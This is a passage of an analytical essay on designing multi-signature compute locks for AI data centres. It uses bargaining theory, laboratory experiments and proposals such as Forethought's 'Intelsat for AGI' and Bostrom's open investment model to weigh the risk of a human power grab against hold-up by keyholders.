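The result of zero needs some caution because the core assumes that walking away from one deal and making another costs nothing. The Shapley value, which makes no such assumption about rival offers, gives each holder 16.7 under 2-of-3 and leaves the user 50. A bargaining model can show where between zero and 16.7 a real price might fall. In the game that David Baron and John Ferejohn devised in 1989 for legislatures, a randomly chosen party proposes a division each round. If enough parties accept, the game ends. Otherwise the total shrinks to a fraction δ of its size, and a party is again chosen at random to propose.

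Let w be the fraction of the total that a holder can expect, and u the user's. Whoever proposes pays each partner it needs just what that partner would expect from another round, δw or δu, and keeps the rest. A holder is the proposer a quarter of the time. Another holder proposes half the time and then picks this one as the second signatory in one case out of two. The user proposes the remaining quarter of the time and picks this holder in two cases out of three. So:

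w = (1 − δu − δw)/4 + δw/4 + δw/6

Since u = 1 − 3w, this gives

w = 3(1 − δ)/(12 − 11δ)

| Value lost in each failed round | Each holder's expected price | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 91.9 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 14.3 | 57.1 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 30.8 |

When delay does little harm, the price is close to zero, as in the core. When delay is ruinous, a 2-of-3 rule protects the user hardly better than a 3-of-3 rule, because the user has no time to go back to the holder who was left out. Under the 3-of-3 rule, each party's expected payoff is 25 whatever δ is.

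Eyal Winter's *Voting and vetoing* (1996) established the general version of this result for committees where only some members have a veto. In every equilibrium of his bargaining game, the members without a veto get nothing. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) describes this as a limit that the shares approach as the loss from delay becomes negligible, which matches the table. In the 2-of-3 example, the user has the veto because nothing runs without the user, and the holders are the replaceable members. Winter also considered weakening veto members by setting a deadline for the talks or adding members without a veto.

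Replaceable holders may also sign too quickly. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) describes a theoretical result about deals whose value may grow with time. If a deal needs everyone's approval, nobody can be left out, so everyone is willing to wait for the larger sum. Under majority rule, a member offered a small share today may take it for fear of getting nothing tomorrow. A keyholder in that position has a reason to approve a training run before the safety tests are finished. The same competition would lower the price a plotter had to pay for signatures, if any holders were willing to sell.

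### Two holders who stick together

Holders can end the competition among themselves by colluding. Suppose A and B agree to sign together or not at all. The user can no longer make a deal with A and C, or with B and C, so only the first step of the proof still holds. C still gets nothing, but A and B now act as a single veto holder. An equal split between the pair and the user gives each side 50.

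Each of the two partners then receives 25, the same as a holder would have received under 3-of-3. The user does better than under 3-of-3, because the partners bargain as one and take half, whereas three separate holders would have taken three quarters. The user's 50 covers the 30 spent in advance, so the run goes ahead.

The user could break the pact by offering A 30 and C 5. A and C would each gain 5, and the user would keep 65. To prevent this, A and B need some way of punishing a defector. Two allied governments that depend on each other for trade or defence have one, but two auditing firms might not.

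Laboratory evidence suggests that people without outside ties gain little by colluding against a veto holder. Sung (2007), in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*, found that players without a veto tried this, but to little effect.

### A holder who wants the stoppage

The calculations so far assume that a holder values the run at nothing, so any payment beats refusing. Suppose instead that one of three mandatory signatories is a rival state whose own AI industry gains 120 if the run never happens. The user can offer at most the full value of the run, 100, so the rival would lose 20 by accepting. The rival could instead pay the user 110 to cancel, and both would come out ahead. Negotiation usually helps people find the outcome that is best for those negotiating, which here is cancelling the run, but patients who would have used a drug from the run have no part in the negotiation.

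A smaller gain from stoppage raises the price of a deal but still allows one. A rival who stood to gain 40 would need at least 40 to sign, and splitting the remaining 60 equally among the four parties would leave the user 15.

Under 2-of-3, the rival's refusal alone does no harm, because the other two holders can sign. But the rival can try to buy a refusal from one of them. The user needs both remaining signatures and can spend at most 50 on each. The rival needs only one more refusal, so offering either holder 51 beats the user's highest offer and still leaves the rival 69 ahead. In this example, any rival that values the stoppage at more than 50 can outbid the user. A designer who relies on 2-of-3 to defeat a freeze must therefore also stop holders from selling their refusals.

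### What an idle week costs

How much a veto holder can charge for its consent depends heavily on the cost of delay, which can be estimated for a large data centre. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank described their Stargate programme as a $500 billion commitment for 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion a gigawatt. A month earlier, Jensen Huang had told investors that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia.

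Cloud companies write off servers over five or six years, and buildings and power equipment last much longer. For a one-gigawatt site, spreading the $35 billion spent on servers over five years and the $15 billion spent on buildings and power equipment over 15 years gives $8 billion a year, or about $154 million a week. Interest at 8% on the full $50 billion would add roughly $77 million a week while the site is new. A four-week refusal therefore wastes more than $600 million worth of the site's useful life, not counting interest.

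The owner has already spent this money regardless of the refusal, so the figure is a stand-in for the value of a week's use. It assumes that nobody would build the site unless they expected a week of running it to earn at least that much after electricity and staff. The true loss could be higher if customers leave for a competitor, or lower if the owner can move urgent work elsewhere or catch up later.

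With that stand-in, a single veto holder who took half of the value of each weekly licence would collect about $77 million a week, or $4 billion a year, from one gigawatt. That share is twice the 25% that Washington charges on H200 sales to China. Few holders could openly demand that much, but a tariff cut or a fishing quota that cost the host country a few hundred million dollars would be cheap compared with a month of idle chips.

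An equal split may overstate the user's share, because the holder loses so little by waiting. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of two people exchanging offers, if offers come in quick succession, each side's share is proportional to the rate at which the other side loses from delay. Suppose the user loses 10% of the run's value each week, while the holder loses 1% because the concession it is waiting for barely loses value. The holder then gets ten elevenths, or about 91 out of 100, and the user gets about 9. A user who must spend 30 in advance will not start on those terms, even with only one veto holder.

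A veto holder would be in a weaker position if it had an urgent need of its own or expected the owner to retaliate, since retaliation can make waiting harmful to the holder too.

### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have run versions of these games with students, who divide real money under different voting rules. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to divide £20, which shrank by 10% whenever a proposal failed. Half the students needed two of the three votes to pass a proposal, and half needed all three. Everyone played 15 games with changing partners and was paid for one, chosen at random.

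Under majority rule 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap arises because unanimity requires three people to agree instead of two. But individual students also rejected more offers when they had a veto. In theory, a member should accept about 30% of the pot, a third of what would remain after a failed round. Students rejected 48% of offers at that level under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Offers above 31% passed about equally often under both rules.

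Miller and Vanberg think students held out less under majority rule because they feared exclusion. In the last ten games under that rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing, so a student who held out risked being that member next time. Under unanimity, holding out was safe because nearly every proposal gave each member at least 30%. The delay lost little money. Under unanimity, 30% of first-round proposals failed and each failure shrank the pot by a tenth, so the average first-round loss was 3% of the pot, compared with 1.3% under majority rule.

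*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) compared groups of three with groups of seven and found that the larger groups did worse under both rules. Miller and Vanberg had expected unanimity to cause a bigger extra delay in the larger groups, but it did not. Discussion does not remove the delay that unanimity causes. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, groups that needed unanimity talked for longer, even though every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end without a deal.

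In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) studied three-person committees in which one member could block any decision. The experiment had 150 participants in 12 sessions, with $10 at stake per committee member. A failed proposal cost either 5% or half of the money. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Veto players won larger shares when they made the proposal, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than veto players were.

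The veto players in the Kagel experiment nevertheless did not fully exploit their power, according to *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020), a survey that pools the data from these games. The Baron–Ferejohn equations, adapted to that committee, predict that the veto player can expect 84% of the pot when a failed round shrinks it by 5%, and 43% when a failed round halves it. The survey also covers an experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues with 160 participants, in which enlarging the committee took away one member's veto. The other members gained substantially, as the theory predicts.

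Each of these committees divided a pot only once. Keyholders would meet again at every renewal, and a concession made at one renewal might become the starting point for the next. Nunnari ran a game with this feature with 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. In each round, three players divided 60 tokens, worth $2, and the previous division stayed in force until the veto player and at least one other agreed on a new one.

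The veto player's share rose from round to round and seldom fell. Once a veto player held at least two thirds of the tokens, that arrangement continued into the next round 97% to 98% of the time. However, roughly equal divisions were more durable than Nunnari's theory predicted, surviving 80% of rounds when players expected a longer game. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* offers a possible theoretical explanation. Patient players without a veto who start with large shares can protect one another, because each knows that taking away the other's share would leave its own exposed.

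With a lock, a holder could win an inspection right or a yearly payment in one dispute and never give it back. Nunnari's theory suggests a partial defence. If the veto player can only accept or reject proposals, its share stays where it began. If it can make proposals even occasionally, its share still grows, but more slowly. His experiment did not test this, and a rule that limits a keyholder to yes or no on the user's request would not stop a diplomat from privately asking for something in return.

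Nunnari's game is an imperfect comparison because his players kept receiving the old division when they disagreed, whereas the chips stop working when a compute licence lapses. That puts far more pressure on the user to give in.

Some refusals come from honest doubt. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe consider a group whose members each have some private information about whether a reform would hurt anyone. Under plain unanimity, a member with a mild doubt can only approve or block the reform. If members can vote yes, vote no or cast a separate veto, and the reform needs a majority and no vetoes, that member can vote no and leave the decision to the others. They prove that this rule is at least as good for everyone as the usual forms of unanimity. It also beat unanimity in their lab experiments, reported in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016),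 although the way they framed the options affected the votes.

Giving keyholders the same three options would add no technical difficulty and would prevent some stoppages that nobody wanted. It would not reduce extraction, because every holder would still have a veto to sell.

### From students to states

Experiments in which students divide £20 can show that a rule changes how people bargain, but not how much a government would charge. In Baranski and Morton's pooled data on the standard games, which have no veto player, the share that proposers demanded barely changed with the cost of delay, although in theory it should. The table of prices under 2-of-3 is therefore a better guide to whether delay raises or lowers the price than to the amounts.

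States might exploit a veto more ruthlessly than students in experiments do. Governments decide in groups, and an experiment by Bradfield and Kagel, included in the survey, found that teams came closer to the theory's predictions than individuals did, with proposers taking larger shares. The stakes are also many millions of times larger for states, and a minister who forgoes a concession out of fairness has to explain it at home.

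On the other hand, states remember how they have been treated, and two allied governments have decades of dealings in which to punish each other. Baranski and Morton found strong evidence that students retaliated against a proposer who had offered them too little, even in a short game among strangers. The experiment also enforced every deal automatically, whereas a veto holder who signs in return for a tariff cut has to trust that the cut will last, and may withhold consent again if it does not.

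These games are hardest to apply to a freeze. The nearest evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Miller and other colleagues, also in the survey, in which 240 participants were to receive different payments if the talks broke down. Those with more to gain from a breakdown voted yes less often. When all three votes were necessary, as under 3-of-3, they received larger offers. When two were enough, as under 2-of-3, proposers tended to leave them out. A rival holding a key should be treated similarly in each case. But participants could not bribe one another to vote no, as the rival in the 2-of-3 example would do.

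## How many keys to issue and who should hold them

The simplest defence against hold-up by a veto holder is to stop requiring their signature. But each signature dropped is one fewer that a plotter must obtain. A designer can calculate with simple arithmetic how many keys a k-of-n rule needs to guard against both dangers.

### Counting signatures

Under a k-of-n rule, the smallest coalition that can license a grab has k members. The smallest that can block a licence has n − k + 1 members, because their refusal leaves only k − 1 possible signers, one too few.

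Suppose the lock should hold even if g holders join a plot, and the chips should keep running even if h holders refuse.

1. The g plotters must fall short of k signatures, so k must be at least g + 1.
2. The n − h holders who still sign must be enough, so k must be at most n − h.
3. Both can be true only if g + 1 is no greater than n − h, so n must be at least g + h + 1.

A stolen key counts as a plotter here, and a lost key or a signing office that has gone offline counts as a refuser.

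| Rule | Signatures a grab needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Plotters withstood (g) | Refusers withstood (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| n-of-n | n | 1 | n − 1 | 0 |

Under a k-of-n rule, a grab takes k signatures and stopping the chips takes n − k + 1 refusals, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1. Raising k by one makes a grab one signature harder and a stoppage one refusal easier. Only an extra key reduces one risk without increasing the other, and the designer must choose which risk to reduce. Adding a sixth key to a 3-of-5 rule protects better against grabs if the rule becomes 4-of-6, and against stoppages if it becomes 3-of-6.

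Three is the smallest number of keys that can prevent one holder from misusing the compute alone and also prevent one holder from blocking its use by refusing. The two-key lock in the fishing-quota example could not have done both under any rule.

### When some holders are more suspect than others

The count above assumes that any g holders might plot together and any h might refuse together. A designer often knows which holders are more likely to do so. For example, a president's office is more likely to plot with a defence ministry than with a foreign government.

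The designer can write two lists, one of every group of holders that might join a grab together and one of every group that might refuse together. A rule that withstands every group on both lists exists if and only if no pair of groups, one from each list, includes all the holders. The proof assumes only that an extra signature never invalidates a licence.

- **Why the condition is necessary.** Suppose a grab group G and a refusal group H together include everyone. If H refuses, all the remaining holders belong to G. Their signatures must be enough, or the chips stop. But then G can license a grab.
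- **Why the condition is sufficient.** Suppose no such pair exists. Let the chips accept a licence whenever everyone outside some listed refusal group has signed it. No listed refusal can then stop the chips. A listed grab group G could license a grab only if it contained everyone outside some refusal group H. G and H would then include all the holders, which contradicts the starting assumption.

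If any g holders might plot and any h might refuse, a group of plotters and a group of refusers can together include all n holders exactly when g + h is at least n. This gives the same count as before. In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer published a condition of the same form for parties that compute jointly on data they want to keep secret from one another.

Suppose the holders are a president's office, a defence ministry, an allied state and an international body. The two domestic holders might plot together, and the two foreign ones might refuse together over a trade dispute. Those pairs include all four holders, so no rule can protect against both the plot and the refusal. Adding a fifth holder that would join neither pair, such as a constitutional court, makes a 3-of-5 rule work. If the two foreign holders refuse, though, the domestic pair needs the court's approval to run anything,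 which gives the court a temporary veto.

### Two cost curves

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the same trade-off for voting in *The Calculus of Consent* in 1962. They asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. As that number rises, each member runs less risk of harm from decisions made over their objection, which Buchanan and Tullock called external costs. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort, especially near unanimity, because each member can then hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and the time and effort of reaching agreement, and it differs from one kind of decision to another.

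The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes apply this reasoning to treaties. In their version, quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), stricter voting rules raise "decision costs" and lower "exploitation costs" because fewer states can be outvoted. Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory, which they attribute in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* less to great powers than to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members.

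This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate the two curves for a lock with five keys. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of joining a given plot and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a given licence.

| Signatures required | Chance that a plot gets enough | Chance that refusals stop a legitimate licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
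| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three lowers the chance of a successful plot by 0.81 percentage points but raises the chance of a stoppage by 7.29 points, nine times as much. The fourth signature is therefore worth requiring only if a successful plot would be more than nine times as bad as a stoppage. For a fifth signature, it would have to be more than 729 times as bad.

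A grab would have to be far worse than 729 idle weeks to justify the fifth signature, because the holders sign every week and plots are rare. If somebody attempts a grab once in 20 years, there are about 1,040 weekly renewals for each attempt, and both ratios rise by that factor. With the earlier estimate of $154 million for an idle week at a one-gigawatt site, a grab would have to cost more than about $1.4 trillion to justify the fourth signature and about $117 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, to justify the fifth.

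These calculations depend heavily on the guessed 10% chance of refusal, and a lower chance would favour stricter rules. The example also leaves out hold-up and the owner's option of moving to unlocked chips, both of which count against unanimity.

Founders of a scheme may still choose unanimity, because states join more readily when nobody can outvote them. About 45% of the international organisations in one post-war data set used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to Forethought's overview. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity, and an organisation running a compute lock would probably be both.

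### Keys that answer to one master

The totals so far include each key as a separate decision. But if two key holders take orders from the same person, their keys amount to one decision, even if the treaty lists them separately.

Take a 3-of-5 rule in which a ministry and a regulator both obey the president. A plot succeeds if the president joins and at least one of the other three holders does, or if the president stays out and all three others join. If each independent party joins with probability p, the chance of success is:

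p(1 − (1 − p)³) + (1 − p)p³ = 3p² − 2p³

A 2-of-3 rule with three independent holders gives the same expression. With p at 10%, the shared master raises the chance of a successful plot from 0.86% to 2.8%. The same formula applies to wrongful refusals, so the five keys protect against plots and wrongful refusals no better than three independent ones would.

If a license requires k of n keys, a party that controls m keys can license anything alone once m reaches k, and can veto any license once m reaches n − k + 1. Three keys therefore give both powers under a 3-of-5 rule, but only the veto under a 4-of-6 rule.

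Splitting one state's vote among several people does not make them independent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention that each state could have several representatives who could vote differently, but they expect that states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

Two key holders can be linked without sharing a formal chain of command. They may depend on the same funder or fear the same police force. If they run the same signing software, a hacker who breaks into one can probably break into the other. The grab list and the refusal list have to be separate because some ties matter for only one of the two dangers. For example, two allied governments might refuse together in a trade dispute but disagree about helping a third country's president arrest his opponents.

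### An ally, an international body and a minority faction

The allied state, the international body and the minority faction in the earlier hold-up examples all had motives to refuse a harmless licence. A designer choosing among them should also ask who could force each one to sign and what it would lose by refusing.

| Holder | Who could force it to sign | What refusing costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Allied state | The host country, if it provides the ally's defence or buys its exports | Retaliation across the whole relationship |
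| International body | Its largest funders, and the states that choose its director | Little for its staff, and perhaps some of its budget |
| Minority faction | Police and courts that the plotters control | Blame from voters who notice |

Ministers in an allied country answer to their own voters, so a plotter in the host country cannot dismiss them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives two further reasons to expect coalitions of democracies to resist a dictatorship. First, each country fears losing power to the others. Second, few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. Both reasons favour giving keys to several allies rather than one.

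An ally that depends on the host is less likely to refuse a licence over a fishing quota dispute, because the host can retaliate, but for the same reason it is also less likely to refuse a licence for a power grab. An ideal holder would face heavy retaliation for refusing a harmless licence and none for refusing a dangerous one. No holder is naturally in that position, since the host's leaders can threaten the same retaliation in both cases.

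If an international body holds a key, its voting rule determines when it can sign. If the body signs only when all its members agree, and the lock requires its signature, every member has a veto over the cluster. Majority voting avoids this, but the majority may consist of states that would welcome a freeze. A director with personal authority to sign can act quickly, but whoever can dismiss the director then has power over how the key is used.

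A minority faction has the strongest reason to refuse to sign for a power grab, because its leaders would probably be among the first people arrested. It is also the easiest key holder to reach by force. But arresting its leaders doesn't let the plotters sign unless they also have the key, so the faction can protect the lock by keeping its key abroad or destroying it before the plotters find it.

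Elections cause another problem with giving a faction a key. When the opposition wins, it holds both its own key and the government's until somebody reassigns one of them. The chips check only the key and not which party is using it. A losing government may also keep a copy of the key it hands over.

Giving one key each to the ally, the international body and the faction, under a 2-of-3 rule, would withstand one plotter and one refuser if the holders were independent, but often they are not. The ally may be the international body's largest funder, and the faction may look to the ally for support in an election. Before deciding how many keys to issue, a designer should trace these ties and treat any holders that would act together as one.

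### Requiring an outside signature

A k-of-n rule sets how many holders must sign but not which ones. Suppose the president's office, the defence ministry and the national regulator hold three of five keys, and two foreign governments hold the others. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, the three domestic holders can authorize a power grab by themselves. A *group requirement* that at least one of the three signatures come from a foreign holder can prevent this.

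The requirement also makes it easier to block a licence. Before, it took any three holders, but now the two foreign governments can do it together. If a rule requires r signatures from a group of m holders, any m − r + 1 of them can block a licence. When r equals m, every member has a veto.

A rule that demands at least one outside signature therefore creates a veto in three situations:

- Only one outside holder exists.
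- There are several outside holders, but they act as one, as two members of a close alliance might.
- Outside holders leave the scheme or lose their keys until one remains. Nobody has amended the rule, but the last holder's refusal now stops the chips.

If the domestic government can command every domestic key, adding more of them does not protect against a plot by that government. The earlier count then applies only to outside keys. To withstand one outsider who joins the plot and another who withholds approval for gain, the designer needs three outside keys and must require two of them.

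International organisations have used group requirements for decades. On substantive questions, the UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes and the agreement of its five permanent members. The permanent members are a group with r equal to m, so each of the five has a veto. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, divides the states on its Council into chambers by interest, as Forethought's overview describes. Important decisions need two thirds of the votes and a majority in each chamber, so one chamber can stop a proposal that all the others support.

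Weighted voting can give a member a veto even if the rules don't name that member. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of votes to change its members' quotas, so the United States, the only member with more than 15%, can block a change on its own.

### Why major states would insist on a veto

Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal requires every member of a small set of approvers, which would be major states or blocs, to sign any change to the rules on flexHEG chips. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. They see two drawbacks to a larger set. Agreement would take longer, and new restrictions would be harder to pass, because each must satisfy the approver least worried about the risk, and that approver would probably be less worried in a larger set.

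The alternative is a k-of-n vote in which some states have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this unless it had enough votes to block new rules alone, because the other states could combine against it. The others could, for example, slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, to settle a political quarrel or to force that country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie know of no mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, so they expect each major state to bargain for a veto in practice.

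The published formula gives the number of votes a state needs to veto new rules as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule. This is one vote too few. If there are ten votes and a rule needs seven, a state with three votes can refuse and the other seven can still pass the rule. The state needs n − k + 1 votes, which is four in this case. A government that relied on the published formula and negotiated for three votes would find in its first serious dispute that it had no veto.

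Aarne and Petrie also give an opposing argument, that a supermajority able to overrule any one state might prevent that state from concentrating power. States might accept such a rule if each was unsure which of them it would one day be used against. The United States is unlikely to be unsure, because it knows that it leads in AI and would be the obvious target.

Their reasoning supports a veto over new restrictions better than a veto over licences, because a state that blocks a restriction keeps its own chips running under the old rules, while a state that refuses a licence stops someone else's chips. Major states could hold only the veto over new restrictions, as long as the old rules do not expire.

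### Nine founders and four ways to count them

"Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, is the most detailed public plan for sharing control of advanced AI among governments. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Member governments would fund one joint project to build it and agree not to train frontier models anywhere else. A stoppage would hurt them because they would have no other project to turn to.

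The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to chip-making (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The plan divides ownership, and with it votes, as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
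| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the aim is to give other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to the United States. Forethought presents the work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it, but the proposal is specific enough to check.

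The new plan is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. When it began in 1964, the United States had about 60% of the votes, and important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that this required at least some European support. After 60 days without agreement on budgets, contracts or launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together. European members could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently, whereas the new plan has no such time limit.

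Only countries vote, so shares held by companies and individuals carry no votes. If those shares also drop out of the total, and countries have bought none of the 23%, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass the two-thirds vote test alone. It can do so until other countries have bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. Since the shares go on sale in stages, the United States would probably start above two thirds even if countries eventually bought most of them.

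If non-voting shares stay in the total, the United States needs another 14.7 points. The other eight founders hold 15 points together, so the nine founders would pass by a third of a point. The plan does not define the total, and a treaty would have to.

Under the founders' test, a major decision needs two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so four can block it. The United States can block a decision alone, because the others can't reach two thirds of the votes without it. To pass one, it needs five of the other eight founders.

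The founders are the United States, the four other Five Eyes members and the four chip-making countries. Either group of four could stop a major decision by acting together. The Five Eyes members already share intelligence with the United States and may be the most likely to follow it. If all five acted as one, they would need only one chip-making country to reach six, so stopping them would require all four chip-making countries to refuse.

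Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, so that they can act as a stronger check on it. A coalition would also make them more likely to refuse together. Its members could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines, which Forethought lists among the ways to persuade the United States to join. Countries with that much leverage can resist a power grab, but they can also demand large concessions in return for their signatures.

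Vote shares are a poor measure of influence over decisions. Lockwood Payton cites a line of research going back to the 1950s that measures how votes translate into influence. One of its standard tools, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives the share of all possible voting orders in which a voter's support turns a losing proposal into a winning one. If the United States passes the vote test alone, it is decisive on major decisions whenever it comes sixth or later among the nine founders, which happens in four-ninths of the orders. Its 52% of the votes would therefore give it 44% of the power on those decisions. Each other founder would have about 7%, whatever its share of the equity. On ordinary decisions, the United States would have all the power.

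The data centres, half of them in the United States, would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". If each of the nine founders can use the switches alone, each has a veto, and New Zealand, for example, could shut down the whole project over an unrelated trade dispute. If all nine must act together, the switches are useless against the United States, the country they are meant to restrain, because it could refuse to take part. Requiring four founders to act together would match the founders' test.

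However many keys are issued, the switches have to work inside American buildings that the government may have sealed, so the signal may never get through. Petrie's expiring licences are meant to avoid this problem.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a note that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests a variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. That way, one founder's refusal would not stop everyone, and a founder would hesitate to destroy its own chips over a quota. But the United States would keep its chips whatever the others did. If ownership followed the founders' equity, it would own 52/67 of the chips, or about 78%.

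The plan would encrypt the models' weights and give each of the nine founders a share of the key, so that any six could decrypt them. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share a secret number this way, a dealer picks a random curve described by a polynomial of degree five whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each party one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve, while five leave every possible secret equally likely. This is a true 6-of-9 rule, with no special role for the United States, but it protects only stored weights. Once six founders have decrypted a model to run it, whoever controls the computers may be able to copy it.

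The four mechanisms therefore differ in who can stop what. The table assumes that non-voting shares do not count toward the total and that countries have not yet bought more than one point.

| Part of the plan | Smallest group that can go ahead | Smallest group that can stop it | In the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | The United States | The United States | Yes |
| Major decisions | The United States and five other founders | The United States, or any four founders | Vote test only |
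| Running the data centres, if any founder can use the kill switches | All nine founders | Any one founder | No |
| Decrypting stored weights | Any six founders | Any four founders | No |

The plain-English draft treaty that Forethought appended to its plan omits most of the plan's protection. It has no founders' test, kill switch or splitting of weights, and major decisions need only two thirds of the vote share. Those decisions include amending the treaty and ruling on which countries are in good standing. Under the reading that gives the United States 67.5%, it could make all of them alone even if eight founders objected, whereas four could block it under the plan. It could therefore amend the treaty before other countries had bought enough shares to stop it.

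This looks like an oversight, since Forethought says it wants "meaningful constraints on US power" for the most important decisions. Negotiators could fix it by writing the founders' test into the treaty and stating which shares count towards the total. They would also need to specify how many founders can use the kill switches.

### A company and its host government

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes dividing control without a new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors worldwide, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks this would reduce the risk of extreme concentrations of power, partly by creating "a kind of dual veto or power structure" in which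 company and government each have significant power.

This is a 2-of-2 lock, like the one held by the government and its ally in the fishing-quota example. One party can't misuse the system alone, but either can block it by refusing. The company can decline to build a system for use against the government's opponents, and it can't deploy something the government has banned. But either can also hold up the other, and the company has a commercial reason to charge for what it supplies.

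The government has most of the ways to compel the company. Bostrom describes how the US government already steers defence contractors as their main customer, through security clearances and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. He adds that regulation may be too slow for fast-moving AI, so his model may need unusually close ties between company and government, up to a formal partnership. The closer those ties become, the more control the government has over both vetoes.

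If there is only one AGI company, the government has no alternative if that company refuses. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one or several, and notes that if one company declines to build a harmful product, a competitor may build it instead. With several companies, the government needs the agreement of only one, so it keeps its veto while individual companies lose theirs. This makes hold-up by a company unlikely, but it also makes a power grab by the government easier, because the government can turn to the most willing company.

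Bostrom would protect the company mainly by having politicians and business leaders at home and abroad own shares in it, which would give them a financial reason to oppose a seizure. He also suggests placing data centres in several countries and adding a technical safeguard much more like a compute lock. Each of M countries would hold a key and regularly send signed messages to data centres in the United States, which would run only as long as at least N messages arrived. Bostrom calls this "fractional veto power". In his example, any two thirds of the countries could stop the data centres, but no country could do so alone.

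If it takes two thirds of nine countries to stop the chips, six must refuse. The number of refusals needed is n − k + 1, where n is the number of countries and k is the number needed to keep the data centres running, so k is four. Forethought's founders' test reverses these numbers, with six founders needed to go ahead and four able to block.

Bostrom's numbers suit his purpose, which is to deter a government from seizing a company without giving any foreign state leverage over it. No country acting alone could demand much in return for its message, since the data centres need messages from only four of the nine countries to run. But a president who had seized the company would also need only four to keep using its chips, and the United States could probably find four governments that depend on it for their defence.

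## What the chips do when the holders cannot agree

A keyholder who withholds a signature stops the chips only if the designer made stopping the default. Under other defaults, the chips might keep running as before, run under older rules, or do only small or pre-approved jobs. How much a holder can demand for its consent depends on which default the owner faces when talks fail.

### Stop unless permitted, or run unless stopped

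Petrie's expiring licences stop a chip unless somebody permits it to continue. Under the US bill on kill switches, models would run until a government department ordered them shut down.

The two arrangements can be equivalent if every holder acts on every question. Suppose there are five holders and the chips run until three of them sign a stop order. Three refusers can then stop the chips and two cannot, just as under a 3-of-5 licence rule. The arrangements differ when a holder does nothing, for example because its office is offline, its key has disappeared or its director is in prison. That holder counts as refusing under the licence rule and as consenting under the stop-order rule.

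If two of the five holders stop responding, the remaining three must all sign under either rule. Under the licence rule, each can demand concessions in return for signing. Under the stop-order rule, a plotter needs to win over only one of them to keep a grab from being stopped.

Plotters can also cause the silence by keeping a stop order from reaching the chips, which is why Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, favour expiring permissions. Four defaults are possible:

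| What happens without agreement | Who gains from a deadlock | What a plotter holding the data centre needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chips stop | Any group that can block a licence | Enough signatures for a licence |
| The chips run until a stop order arrives | The owner | A way to keep the order out |
| The chips run under the old rules | Holders who prefer the old rules | Enough signatures to extend them |
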